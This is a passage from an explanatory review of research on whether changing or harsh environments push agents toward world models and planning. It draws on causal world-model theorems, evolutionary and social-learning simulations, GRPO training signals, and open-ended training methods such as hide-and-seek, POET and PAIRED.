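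The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent's best choice flips. Say that a trip inland earns 10 if plants have grown and nothing otherwise, while staying by the sea always earns 4. Plants grow with probability 0.8 after rain and 0.2 without it. An observer who knows the payoffs but not these probabilities can recover them from the choices of an optimal agent:

- **Make it rain, then clear the plants away with probability q.** The agent stops going inland when q passes 0.5. At that point the trip must be worth 4, so the chance of finding plants is 0.4. Half of the plants are gone, so the chance that they grow after rain is 0.8.
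- **Make it rain with probability q, and keep it dry otherwise.** The agent starts going inland when q passes 1/3. The chance of plants is again 0.4 at that point, and rain accounts for 0.8 × 1/3 of it. The remainder implies a chance of 0.2 in dry weather.

Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret after any such change. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so good decisions depend on knowing how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms.

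The original theorem covers only decisions that do not alter the part of the environment that the reward depends on. A forager's trip, for instance, must not affect whether the plants have grown. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction. It also demonstrates a method for extracting causal knowledge from agents in single-agent and multi-agent environments, so the argument can apply to multi-agent training.

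### Many goals in a stable world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached a similar conclusion about agents whose environment never changes. Their agents pursue goals made up of steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in it. Here δ is a failure rate: for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ with

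|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

To see how choices can reveal a probability, imagine a lever that opens a door 30% of the time. Before touching it, the agent must commit to one of two goals: that the door opens at most r times in 100 tries, or that it opens more than r times. The chances of success are as follows:

| r | "At most r" | "More than r" |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 38% | 62% |
| 29 | 46% | 54% |
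| 30 | 55% | 45% |
| 31 | 63% | 37% |

An optimal agent chooses "more than r" up to r = 29 and "at most r" from r = 30. Someone who saw only these choices could conclude that the lever works about 30% of the time. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 that always makes the same choice for the same goal could switch anywhere from 28 to 32, which still gives the probability to within 0.02. The general bound is looser. A goal with 100 tries has a depth of 201, one step for the initial choice and two for each try, and at that depth the bound allows an error of 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.065 for the weaker one.

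*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin would always have at least half of the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

Richens and colleagues also proved that short-sighted agents don't need a world model. If every goal concerns only what happens immediately after the agent's first action, even a perfect policy places no limits on what the transition probabilities could be. Such an agent has to know which lever is most likely to open a door, but not how likely. A famine that rewards only grabbing the nearest food would therefore give no reason to expect a world model.

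They tested their method on randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on records of random movement. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the world models extracted from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them, but the average error was still low. Nayebi (2026) later proved a version of the theorem that requires low regret only on average, in *What Capable Agents Must Know*.

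Whether an agent needs a world model depends partly on how varied its goals are. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who initially knows nothing about a world with n states and m actions, and then learns the optimal policy for a single reward. The observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information. In a world with 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full model may need as many as 2,000 transition probabilities.

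This weakens the case that harsh conditions are a special cause of modelling. Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could remove the need for theories in which uncertain resources or a complex social life drove the evolution of cognition, because varied goals in a stable world already require a model. They still leave a role for danger, since an agent that had to succeed without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure meant death, would need the competence that their theorem assumes.

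Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. In a stable world, an agent with many goals must predict how many plants and gulls there will be after each action, but it does not need to know whether the plants attract the gulls or the gulls spread the plants. If someone scares the gulls away, the agent needs to know which is true to predict what will happen to the plants.

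### Working out which world it is

The agents in the 2024 theorem know what has changed, but most agents in an unstable environment would have to find out. Richens and Everitt point out that having to find out can't reduce what an agent needs to know, because an agent that copes without the information could also cope if it had it and ignored it. An agent that has to find out also needs memory.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, considered pairs of environments that look identical at some fork but require different actions there. Suppose that any good agent reaches the fork with probability at least ρ, by step T at the latest, and that a wrong action there costs at least g. If the agent's regret in both environments is less than

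½ ρ γᵀ g,

where γ is now the discount factor on later reward, then the contents of its memory at the fork must differ between the two environments. The ½ is there because an agent that can't tell the environments apart must choose the same way in both. However it divides its choices, it takes the wrong action at least half of the time in one of them.

They tested this in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm it should reach. In one version of the world, the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. Each kind of agent trained for 5,000 episodes, in eight separate runs. Yamin and colleagues then checked whether a linear probe could tell from an agent's internal state which version it was in:

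| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, first visit to fork | Probe accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 48% | 50% |
| Sees its last few steps | 88% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent memory of positions | 75% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent memory of positions and actions | 78% | 48% | 100% |

A simple agent without memory succeeded every time if it received a label identifying the version.

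A second theorem in the same work states that memory contains a model of what each action does when it holds enough information to estimate the value of each action for a suitable set of one-step test goals. In ForkWorld, a small network that read the position-only recurrent memory mispredicted the agent's next position at the fork 17% of the time, while always guessing the most common outcome was wrong 46% of the time. The same method did no better than that guess when it read the internal state of the agent without memory.

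In ForkWorld, a single bit of memory is enough, together with a rule such as "if 'up' took you down, press 'down' instead". Nayebi proved a related result with the same limitation. The theorem requires memory to register a change in conditions when the change reverses the best choice, but doesn't require it to register changes that never affect a choice.

ForkWorld also shows how harshness could work against modelling. Nothing in the corridor revealed whether the controls were swapped, so no agent could know on its first visit. The agents found out by entering an arm and coming back. If the wrong arm had been fatal, memory would have been useless, and no agent could have done better than chance.

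### From instability to planning

To get from these theorems to the claim that instability speeds up planning, one has to accept five statements:

1. Agents in an unstable environment need low regret across a wide range of changes.
2. Some agents achieve it.
3. Agents that achieve it have a world model.
4. They acquire the model sooner than agents in a stable environment would.
5. They use it to plan.

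The theorems establish only the third.

Real environments usually change in far fewer ways than the theorems require. If an intervention can leave each of ten yes-or-no variables alone, force it on, force it off or flip it, there are about a million combinations (4¹⁰), even before any mixing. An environment that alternates between wet and dry seasons tests an agent in only two conditions, which it could handle with two reflexes and a way of telling the seasons apart. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, but not the whole model. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved that agents which can carry out intentions expressed in language must have partial world models, covering the states and actions relevant to those intentions.

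Survival may not require low regret either, since it may be enough for an individual agent to lose less than its neighbours. The 2024 theorem concerns agents that cope with a change without further training. A population can instead adapt by evolving new reflexes after each change, and it may persist for a very long time without any individual having a model of the changes.

Even if success requires a model, training may not produce one. Richens and Everitt say explicitly that the incentive to learn a causal model does not make a simple reward signal sufficient for learning one. If gulls and plants always appear together in an agent's experience, training on that experience may never reveal which causes which. In a small example, instability harmed the ForkWorld agent without memory. It could have succeeded half of the time by always committing to one arm, but the two versions of the world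 pulled its training in opposite directions, and it often stayed at the fork until time ran out. Even a recurrent agent that received the identifying label succeeded only 78% of the time, so lack of information was not the only obstacle.

The theorems also contain no training times, so they cannot show that a model appears sooner in a changing world. Their guarantees are weakest early in training, when agents can manage only shallow goals. At a depth of 3, which allows one pull of the lever, the error bound for an event with a probability of 0.5 is 0.5, no better than guessing. The 20-state agents got their models from random experience of a world that never changed. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) reports that a causal model of two variables adapts faster by a large factor when an intervention changes the cause.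 But how fast an existing causal model adapts is little evidence of how long an agent takes to acquire one.

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not what the agent uses it for. The lever agent could pass every test with a stored list of switching points. The list contains the lever's probability, but the agent could read an answer from it without planning, because it wouldn't need to compare possible futures.

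Cifuentes provides an even starker case in a proof about agents that can't fully observe their world. One optimal strategy is to pick the more likely goal and then move at random. This works because random movement eventually brings the agent back to the lever as often as necessary, and the goals have no deadline. The agent's opening choice requires knowledge of the lever, but nothing it does afterwards looks like planning. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if delay were penalized, as it would be for any agent that could starve. The result also depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world. If they refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that can observe nothing may be optimal without knowing how the world works.

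### What selection could still favour

These objections still allow the weaker claim that, once some agents have world models, training that rewards success across many changes favours them over agents without. The 2024 results support this claim because they show that an accurate causal model makes low regret possible and that very low regret requires one. In terms of the Price equation, reward and model accuracy should then covary positively.

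How strongly selection favours world models depends on how often the world changes and how much harm a change does. Suppose that a reflexive agent earns 10 in normal conditions and nothing after a change, while a modelling agent earns 9 in both because modelling uses energy. The modelling agent earns more on average if changes affect over 10% of episodes. If the reflexive agent instead loses 5 after a change, the threshold falls to about 7%. Harsher consequences can therefore strengthen selection for modelling, as long as the model protects the agent from them and the agent can find out what has changed.

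Limited memory would also favour a model over a long list of stored responses. The forum post *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* argues that stored responses fail if the environment is so varied that a new situation rarely resembles any in memory. The agent must then work out what state the world is in and derive a response from that. In the framework of Richens and colleagues, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store an answer for each. A complete model of a 20-state world, however, needs only 2,000 probabilities. The forum post does not conclude that such an agent would search for ways to reach a goal, because the agent might instead compute the right action from the state of the world, much as a calculator does.

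It is less clear whether selection can build a model gradually. Richens and Everitt show that when a causal model is already nearly accurate, the regret it allows shrinks in proportion to its remaining errors, so small improvements to the model can improve performance. They don't show this for crude models. An agent that acts on a bad model may do worse than one with a good reflex, and harsh selection could then remove the agents that use models before those models become accurate enough to help.

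## Experiments with changing environments

Experiments with changing environments have mostly measured properties such as network size, how readily mutations switch an ability on or off, and how often agents copy one another, all of which are easier to measure than world models.

### Three hypotheses about large brains

Biologists have proposed three ways in which brain size and changing environments could be related:

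- **Cognitive buffer.** Changing environments select for large brains, because learning and flexible behaviour help animals survive bad seasons.
- **Expensive brain.** Brains use a lot of energy, so an animal can afford a larger one only if it finds more food or spends less on other organs. Changing environments make food harder to get, and large brains become unaffordable.
- **Colonisation.** Large brains evolve in stable places with plenty of food, and later allow their owners to move into variable ones.

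Comparing living species can't easily distinguish the buffer hypothesis from the colonisation hypothesis, because both fit the finding that large-brained birds often live in variable habitats. A simulation can rerun the history with events in different orders.

*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) evolved neural networks that foraged on a grid, where colour showed whether an item was food or poison. Each 100-step episode had between one and four seasons, each with its own colours. Every agent trained by reinforcement learning for 1,000 episodes before the researchers scored it. Offspring inherited network structure and starting weights, but nothing learned in training. Each run had 400 generations of 150 agents, and each condition had 20 runs.

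When all agents used the same amount of energy per step, networks grew in every environment, and the number of seasons made no significant difference to their final size. When agents with larger networks used more energy, networks that evolved with four seasons ended up significantly smaller than those that evolved with one or two. This fits the expensive brain hypothesis. Agents with four seasons gathered about 3.6 fewer items per episode than agents with one, after subtracting poison from food. Each additional item was associated with about 14.5 more nodes and connections, so the shortfall corresponds to about 52 fewer nodes and connections, compared with the 254 that networks started with.

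Penalizing size made networks smaller in all four environments without significantly reducing the food they gathered, so the smaller networks were probably no less capable. The seasons were also undemanding, because no colour ever switched between food and poison. An agent that knew four safe colours and four dangerous ones could ignore the season. Adding seasons did not make selection harsher either, since the best 15 of the 150 agents reproduced in every environment.

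### Stable first, or always changing

In *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026) tested the colonisation hypothesis by giving populations different histories. One group had four seasons from the beginning. Another started with one season and switched suddenly to four, and a third gained one season every 100 generations. All three had four seasons from generation 300 until the run ended at generation 1,100. Each generation had 150 networks, and there were 20 runs for each history.

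The researchers also varied how predictable the seasons were. In predictable worlds, each season always had the same colours, while in unpredictable worlds every change of season brought new ones. Agents could learn during their lives through a simple rule that strengthened connections between active neurons when reward was higher than usual. They had 50 practice episodes in each trial before their scores counted.

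The energy charge per step was

E = 0.01 × (current network size / starting network size),

where size is the number of connections plus the number of nodes other than inputs. A network of the starting size therefore paid 1 unit per 100-step episode, which is the value of one food item. A network twice that size had to find one more item per episode to break even.

This is how the two groups that started in a stable world compared with the group that always had four seasons:

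| Seasons | History | Final network size | Food gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Sudden switch | Larger | No significant difference |
| Predictable | Gradual change | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Unpredictable | Sudden switch | Larger | More |
| Unpredictable | Gradual change | Larger | More |

The results count against the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which predicts that the always-changing group would have the largest networks. They fit the colonisation hypothesis better, but networks barely grew in the stable world. The correlation between generation and network size there was only 0.037, where 1 would mean steady growth. Networks shrank in the changing worlds, so the stable start seems mainly to have postponed the shrinking, and some of the difference in size might disappear in a longer run.

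It is also unclear whether the larger networks caused the better foraging. Agents with a stable start had evolved for many generations in an easier world and may have inherited better starting weights or learning rates. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a group with the same history but smaller networks.

The paper is only four pages long and tests a single penalty on network size. The penalty matters a great deal, since the number of seasons had no significant effect on size in the earlier study, which had no such penalty. Neither study examined its networks for stored plans, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player, so even the larger networks may have only reflexes.

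### Rewarding and punishing the same ability

Foraging agents can learn during their lives, but a population of Avida's self-copying programs has to follow a change by evolving. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, began with a program that could already perform two logic operations, XOR and EQU. Performing XOR always made a program run eight times as fast. The effect of EQU depended on the treatment:

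| Treatment | First half of each cycle | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 32 times as fast | 32 times as fast |
| Benign | 32 times as fast | No effect |
| Harsh | 32 times as fast | 32 times as slow |

Each cycle lasted about 30 generations. The researchers ran 50 populations of up to 3,600 programs through 200 cycles of each treatment. Under the harsh treatment, EQU abruptly disappeared whenever it became harmful and returned quickly when it became useful again.

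To find out what had made this possible, Canino-Koning and colleagues took the most common program from each population and created all 3,025 of its single mutants. More of these mutants had lost EQU in the changing environments than in the static one. More of those that had lost it could also regain it through one further mutation elsewhere. The researchers then calculated the chance that an offspring performs a different set of operations without being less fit:

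D = (1 − μd)ᴸ − (1 − μc)ᴸ.

Here μ is the mutation rate per instruction, L is the number of instructions, d is the share of mutations that are harmful, and c is the share that change the program's operations. With the experiment's values of μ = 0.00075 and L = 121, D would be about 0.9% if 60% of mutations were harmful and 70% changed the operations. D was higher in both changing environments than in the static one, and highest under the harsh treatment.

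Selection had therefore moved these populations to genomes that could easily lose and regain EQU. That is a kind of evolvability, but no individual program had to detect which half of the cycle it was in. Canino-Koning and colleagues think much of the effect came from hitchhiking, because each round of losing and regaining EQU left extra code behind.

The harsh treatment also reduced variety. A single lineage took over the population an average of 88 times, compared with 21 times under the benign treatment and 18 in the static environment. Each harsh switch acted as a bottleneck, but the survivors were those with the right response to EQU.

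In a second stage of the same length, the researchers rewarded 75 additional operations, each of which made a program about 1.23 times as fast. Populations still in harsh cycles discovered fewer of these than populations in benign cycles, and performed fewer operations than the benign or static populations. This makes sense because dropping EQU at the right moment made a program 32 times as fast, while a program would need about 17 of the new operations to gain as much. When the harsh cycles stopped at the start of this stage, populations were slow to discover new operations at first but eventually caught up with the static group.

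Before the new operations were rewarded, however, the harsh populations had found a median of 28 of them, compared with about 22 in the other treatments. Harsh change made populations explore more widely but made it harder for them to build on what they found. Planning might appear sooner in such a population, then vanish at the next switch unless it helped immediately.

### When copying others pays

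Agents can also cope with change by learning from others. This doesn't require planning, since an agent can copy a successful neighbour without knowing why the behaviour works. More experiments have studied social learning than planning, and their results conflict on whether instability favours social learning.

In *Testing the Variability Selection Hypothesis*, Borg and Channon (2012) examined Richard Potts's proposal that an increasingly variable climate favoured versatile behaviour in human ancestors. Each of their agents was a string of 100 bits, scored by how many bits matched a target string. Agents could learn individually by flipping bits at random, or socially by copying bits from a successful agent, and could undo any learning that lowered their score.

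When each target bit changed about once per generation, populations without learning scored about 50, no better than chance. Those that could learn did better, and social learning became much more common than individual learning when both could evolve. The same happened when the target never changed, so Borg and Channon concluded that variability was "sufficient but not necessary" for social learning to have an advantage.

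Borg and Channon then made the simulation harsher by killing every agent that scored below 50 and ending the run if ten or fewer survived. This threat of extinction reversed the advantage of social learning. When the environment changed rapidly throughout, half of the populations that could only learn individually survived, and all the others died out. When change started slowly and sped up, every population with only individual learning survived, and the others again died out. Borg and Channon suggest that copying had made the agents too alike during the calmer period.

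Social learning could still succeed if individual learning evolved first. All of these populations survived accelerating change that began at a medium rate, but none survived if the environment began static or nearly static. These runs were twice as long, so change accelerated half as fast, which may explain some of the improvement.

In a 2023 computer model, instability hindered social learning even without the risk of extinction. All the agents learned by trial and error to choose among several behaviours, one of which gave the highest reward. Social learners also started life with information from a successful member of the previous generation. The more often the best behaviour changed between generations, the less often social learning took over. Social learning withstood more frequent change when agents had many behaviours to choose from, and usually when they had less time to learn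 for themselves.

The results probably differ because the agents copied different individuals. Borg and Channon's agents copied contemporaries who were doing well under current conditions, while those in the 2023 model copied predecessors whose knowledge could be out of date. The 2023 agents were also better at learning alone, because they kept track of the reward from each behaviour instead of flipping bits blindly. The results can both be right, since more frequent change makes old information less useful and current information more useful.

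In *The experimental evolution of human culture*, Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022) ran evolutionary simulations with 4,800 people in place of programmed agents. Participants judged whether a display had more blue or yellow dots, and the correct answer switched every ten generations. A simulated gene determined whether a person saw the dots or only other people's earlier answers. Each of the 180 simulations had 40 generations of 40 agents, and each person played an agent in many simulations.

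Looking at the dots reduced the payoff. A correct answer was worth 1 to someone who looked and 1.69 to someone who copied, and a wrong answer was worth 0 and 0.09 respectively. Copying therefore had a higher average payoff if the copied answers were right more than 57% of the time, even compared with someone who looked and never misjudged the dots.

By the end of each stable period, between 67% and 74% of agents had the copying gene. After a switch, this share fell by 16 percentage points when copiers saw one earlier answer, and by 46 points when they saw all 40 answers from the previous generation. Copiers who saw more answers tended to follow the majority, which made them more accurate in stable periods and less accurate after a change. Immediately after a switch, 11% of copiers with 40 answers were right, compared with 29% of those with one.

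The drop was 34 points when copiers with 40 answers could also pay to see the dots. They paid to look most often one generation after a switch, when disagreement among their predecessors suggested that something had changed. But the environment was unstable in every simulation, so the experiment cannot show whether instability made copying more common. Also, only the simulated gene that controlled what people saw evolved, not their own minds.

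### Passing on a rule or an explanation

An experiment on fishing advice comes closer to comparing reflexes with world models. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) divided 1,093 people into 12 groups, each with six generations of about 15. Participants chose a bait, saw which fish it caught and left a message for the next generation. Messages were more likely to be passed on if their writers had picked the better bait more often.

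In six groups, each bait usually caught the same fish throughout. In the other six, the pairing of baits and fish switched every generation, but the most valuable fish stayed the same. A rule such as "use this bait" worked only in the stable groups. "Aim for this fish" was useful in both, but people still had to find the right bait themselves. Nobody told the participants that conditions could change between generations, and the prices they saw for their fish gave no information about which fish was best.

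By the last generation, 95.5% of messages in the stable groups mentioned bait and only 23.6% mentioned fish. In the variable groups, 78.7% mentioned fish, and most also mentioned bait, usually to explain which bait caught which fish. Instability favoured information about goals and causes over simple instructions, much as one might expect from the world-model theorems.

However, it did not clearly help people catch better fish. Performance improved significantly over the generations in the stable groups but not in the variable ones, possibly because the explanations were out of date by the time anyone read them. Selection changed which information the participants passed on, but it did not give them the ability to use it, since they could already reason about causes before the experiment began.

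### Speed, predictability and cost

The effect of instability depends on how fast conditions change relative to a lifetime, whether agents can tell what has changed, and how much cognition reduces an agent's reward. To see how these combine, suppose an agent lives for 100 steps in a world that alternates between two states, and receives a reward of 1 on each step when its behaviour suits the current state and 0 otherwise. A population without learning can keep one behaviour, which is right half the time, or evolve a new one after each change, which takes 1,000 steps. A learner takes 10 steps to find the right behaviour, both at birth and after every change, and the ability to learn reduces its reward by 0.1 per step.

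| Time between changes | Best average without learning | Average with learning, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 50 steps | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 steps, or 100 lifetimes | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Learning is the better strategy only at the middle speed of change. When change is faster, knowledge becomes obsolete too soon, and when it is slower, the right behaviour has time to evolve. If learning lowered the score by 0.35 per step, it would be the worse strategy at all three speeds. If a reliable signal such as temperature revealed the current state, an agent with one fixed response for each state could score 1 on every step without learning.

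Lakhman and Burtsev (2012), in *Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior*, similarly found that change helped only up to a point. Their agents lived in a world of eight switches and earned rewards by setting them in particular sequences. In the unstable version, each switch had a 0.85% chance of flipping randomly at every step, or about 17 flips across all switches in a lifetime of 250 steps. Agents that evolved with these changes earned significantly more than agents in the same worlds without them. Performance fell sharply when the researchers increased the rate further. They attribute this decline to constant change destabilising every policy, but did not publish the data for it.

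Some of the benefit at the lower rate may have come directly from the random flips, which could get an agent out of an unproductive loop. The agents also evolved short-term memory, and some chose different actions in the same situation depending on at least four earlier states. Lakhman and Burtsev didn't compare memory in worlds with and without random changes, so the experiment doesn't show that the changes caused memory to evolve.

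*Origins of Knowledge* describes experiments in which Dunlap and Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or a smell over dozens of generations of fruit flies. Here too, the reliability of these associations affected the flies' ability to learn.

In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) found a comparable pattern in small versions of the networks behind language models. These networks could either store a task in their weights or work it out from examples in the prompt. They generally came to rely on their weights when tasks stayed the same during training, but they relied on the prompt when tasks changed quickly and the examples were accurate.

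Which strategy appeared first depended on the task. In a stable image-labelling task, networks used the prompt early in training and their weights later. In a curve-fitting task with moderate change, they used their weights first and learned to use the prompt later. Ku and colleagues attribute this to how hard each strategy is to learn. An environment can therefore favour a flexible strategy eventually without producing it early, and the same could be true of planning.

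Accurate foresight can be dangerous if a long stable period ends suddenly. *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments* (Xue, Costopoulos and Guichard, 2011) modelled populations that differed in how accurately they chose the most beneficial new behaviours. The most accurate populations adapted so closely to the stable period that a rapid reversal could drive them extinct. Less accurate populations stayed closer to what worked on average over time. Choosing behaviours in this way is closer to planning than network size or copying is.

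Repeated change can also make gradient learners worse at learning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on sequences of 20 tasks, with no signal when the task changed. A standard reinforcement learning method lost plasticity, meaning it became less able to learn new tasks. Versions designed to prevent this learned better but forgot more of the earlier tasks.

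Evolution strategies, which improve a network by averaging over many noisy copies, more often struck a good balance. They significantly outperformed every reinforcement learning method in 8 of 18 settings, and no reinforcement learning method significantly outperformed them. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that training with noisy weights finds networks that keep working when their weights change a little. If some of those nearby weights also solve the next task, the network can learn it without losing the old one. But when the controls reversed in two of the simpler tasks, evolution strategies learned only one version, because almost all the noisy copies scored the same after the switch and selection depends on differences in score.

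## Graded difficulty in open-ended training

Reinforcement learning depends on differences in score just as evolution strategies do. GRPO, the group-relative method described earlier, weights each of a model's attempts at a task by

(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation).

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a group of eight attempts gives these values:

| Successes | Group average | Value for each success | Value for each failure |
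|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 (0%) | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 of 8 (50%) | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 of 8 (100%) | 1 | 0 | – |

Tasks that every attempt solves therefore teach the model nothing, just like tasks that every attempt fails. According to *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ,

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts. For eight attempts it is highest, at 99%, when p is 50%.

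Tasks that need planning often give a reward only after many correct steps, which makes all-failed groups more likely. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) considers a chain of H steps in which a single wrong action makes the attempt fail. If each action is right with probability ε, an attempt succeeds with probability εᴴ. With eight attempts per group and ε = 0.5, about one group in 128 contains a success on a ten-step chain, but only one in 131,000 on a twenty-step chain. If practice on the shorter chain raised ε to 0.9, and the skill carried over, 65% of groups on the longer chain would contain a success. An agent that started on the longer chain might never reach ε = 0.9.

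A model can learn even when every attempt in a group fails. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary perfect attempt to each group, so that all the real failures score below the average and training discourages them. This steers the model away from what it tried but doesn't show it what would have worked. Partial credit is more informative because some failed attempts can be closer to success than others.

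Open-ended training aims to keep tasks within reach by generating new tasks or opponents as agents improve.

### Hide-and-seek

Opponents can make a task progressively harder without a designer. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone playing alone on a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge of the board, there is nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Leibo and colleagues call a sequence of challenges that agents create for one another an autocurriculum. Agents explore because their old behaviour stops working, even if nothing rewards exploration.

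The best-known example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders have the first 40% of each game to prepare while the seekers can't move. After that, each hider earns 1 point per step if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' rewards are the reverse. Nothing rewards the use of boxes or ramps directly, but six strategies appeared in turn:

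| New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders first lock the ramps far from the shelter | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
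| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

The agents competed in every version of the game, but fewer stages appeared when the games varied less. All six appeared with the usual random variation in team size, objects and walls. Removing the walls reduced this to four, and also fixing the team size, the boxes and the starting positions reduced it to two.

Baker and colleagues then gave the hide-and-seek agents five other tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents previously trained to seek out rarely visited situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks. They were slightly worse than the agents trained to explore at counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall, and slower than the agents that started from scratch at learning to build a shelter around an object.

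Later strategies did not reliably bring more general ability. Agents from the sixth stage were 20% better than agents from the first at locking a box and returning to their starting point, which requires memory. But agents from the first stage were the best at counting boxes. They also did about as well as later agents on the building tasks, even though tool use had not yet appeared at that stage.

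None of these tests measured planning. The hiders had lost many games to ramps by the time they began locking them away before the seekers could move, so they could have done this without any foresight, by following a reflex such as "if a ramp is loose, lock it." To test for planning, the researchers could have checked whether the network represented the location of a shelter before the hiders built it, as Bush and colleagues looked for routes in the Sokoban player.

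### Obstacle courses of the right difficulty

Other methods generate the environment instead of the opponent. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET starts with flat ground and repeatedly alters existing courses at random. It keeps a new course only if the walker assigned to it already scores between 50 and 300, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. A walker counts as solving a course if it reaches the end and scores at least 230. Each course has its own walker, and POET regularly checks whether a walker from another course would do better.

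Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on some of the hard courses that POET had solved, using the same learning algorithm. In five attempts at each, the best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on a course with high stumps.

These walkers had a learning signal because they earned points for any forward movement. But they lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still until time ran out. The harsh penalty made them cautious before they had the skill to get across.

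Gradually increasing the difficulty helped but was not enough on its own. In another comparison, walkers progressed from flat ground towards one of POET's courses in small steps, moving on whenever they scored 200. They often succeeded on the easiest group of target courses but not on the two harder groups. POET solved none of the hardest group when Wang and colleagues stopped it from moving walkers between courses.

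These moves could help a walker find a better solution to an easy task by training it under slightly harder conditions. One walker had learned to cross flat ground in a crouch, and 3,000 more rounds of training there did not change this. A copy that moved to a course with small stumps kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up. When the upright walker returned to flat ground, it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the crouching one.

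The comparison with gradual training favours POET because every target was a course POET had already solved. The training budget also counted only the steps along each course's line of descent, although POET was training up to 20 walkers in parallel.

### Regret as a measure of difficulty

POET's limits of 50 and 300 suit one walking task, and a designer would have to choose new ones for another. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used regret instead, the shortfall from the best possible reward. Their method, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second agent alongside the first:

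regret = (second agent's reward) − (first agent's reward).

A third network designs mazes and earns the regret as its reward. Illustrative scores show how this differs from rewarding the designer whenever the first agent does badly:

| Maze | Second agent | First agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long winding route | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
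| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded for regret, the gap between the second agent's score and the first's, earns more from a short detour than from a winding route, because the second agent scores higher when it reaches the goal quickly. It therefore tends to choose the easiest maze that the first agent can't yet solve, and has to find harder ones as that agent improves. A designer rewarded only for the first agent's failure would earn as much by walling in the goal as by building a winding route.

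Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained by a hostile designer. Agents trained on random layouts solved neither.

In another test, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The adversary's maximum strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. Under a hostile adversary, the robot's reward then fell to zero and stayed there. Difficulty had risen gradually, but on a fixed schedule that didn't adjust to the robot's skill. An adversary rewarded for regret kept the task solvable.

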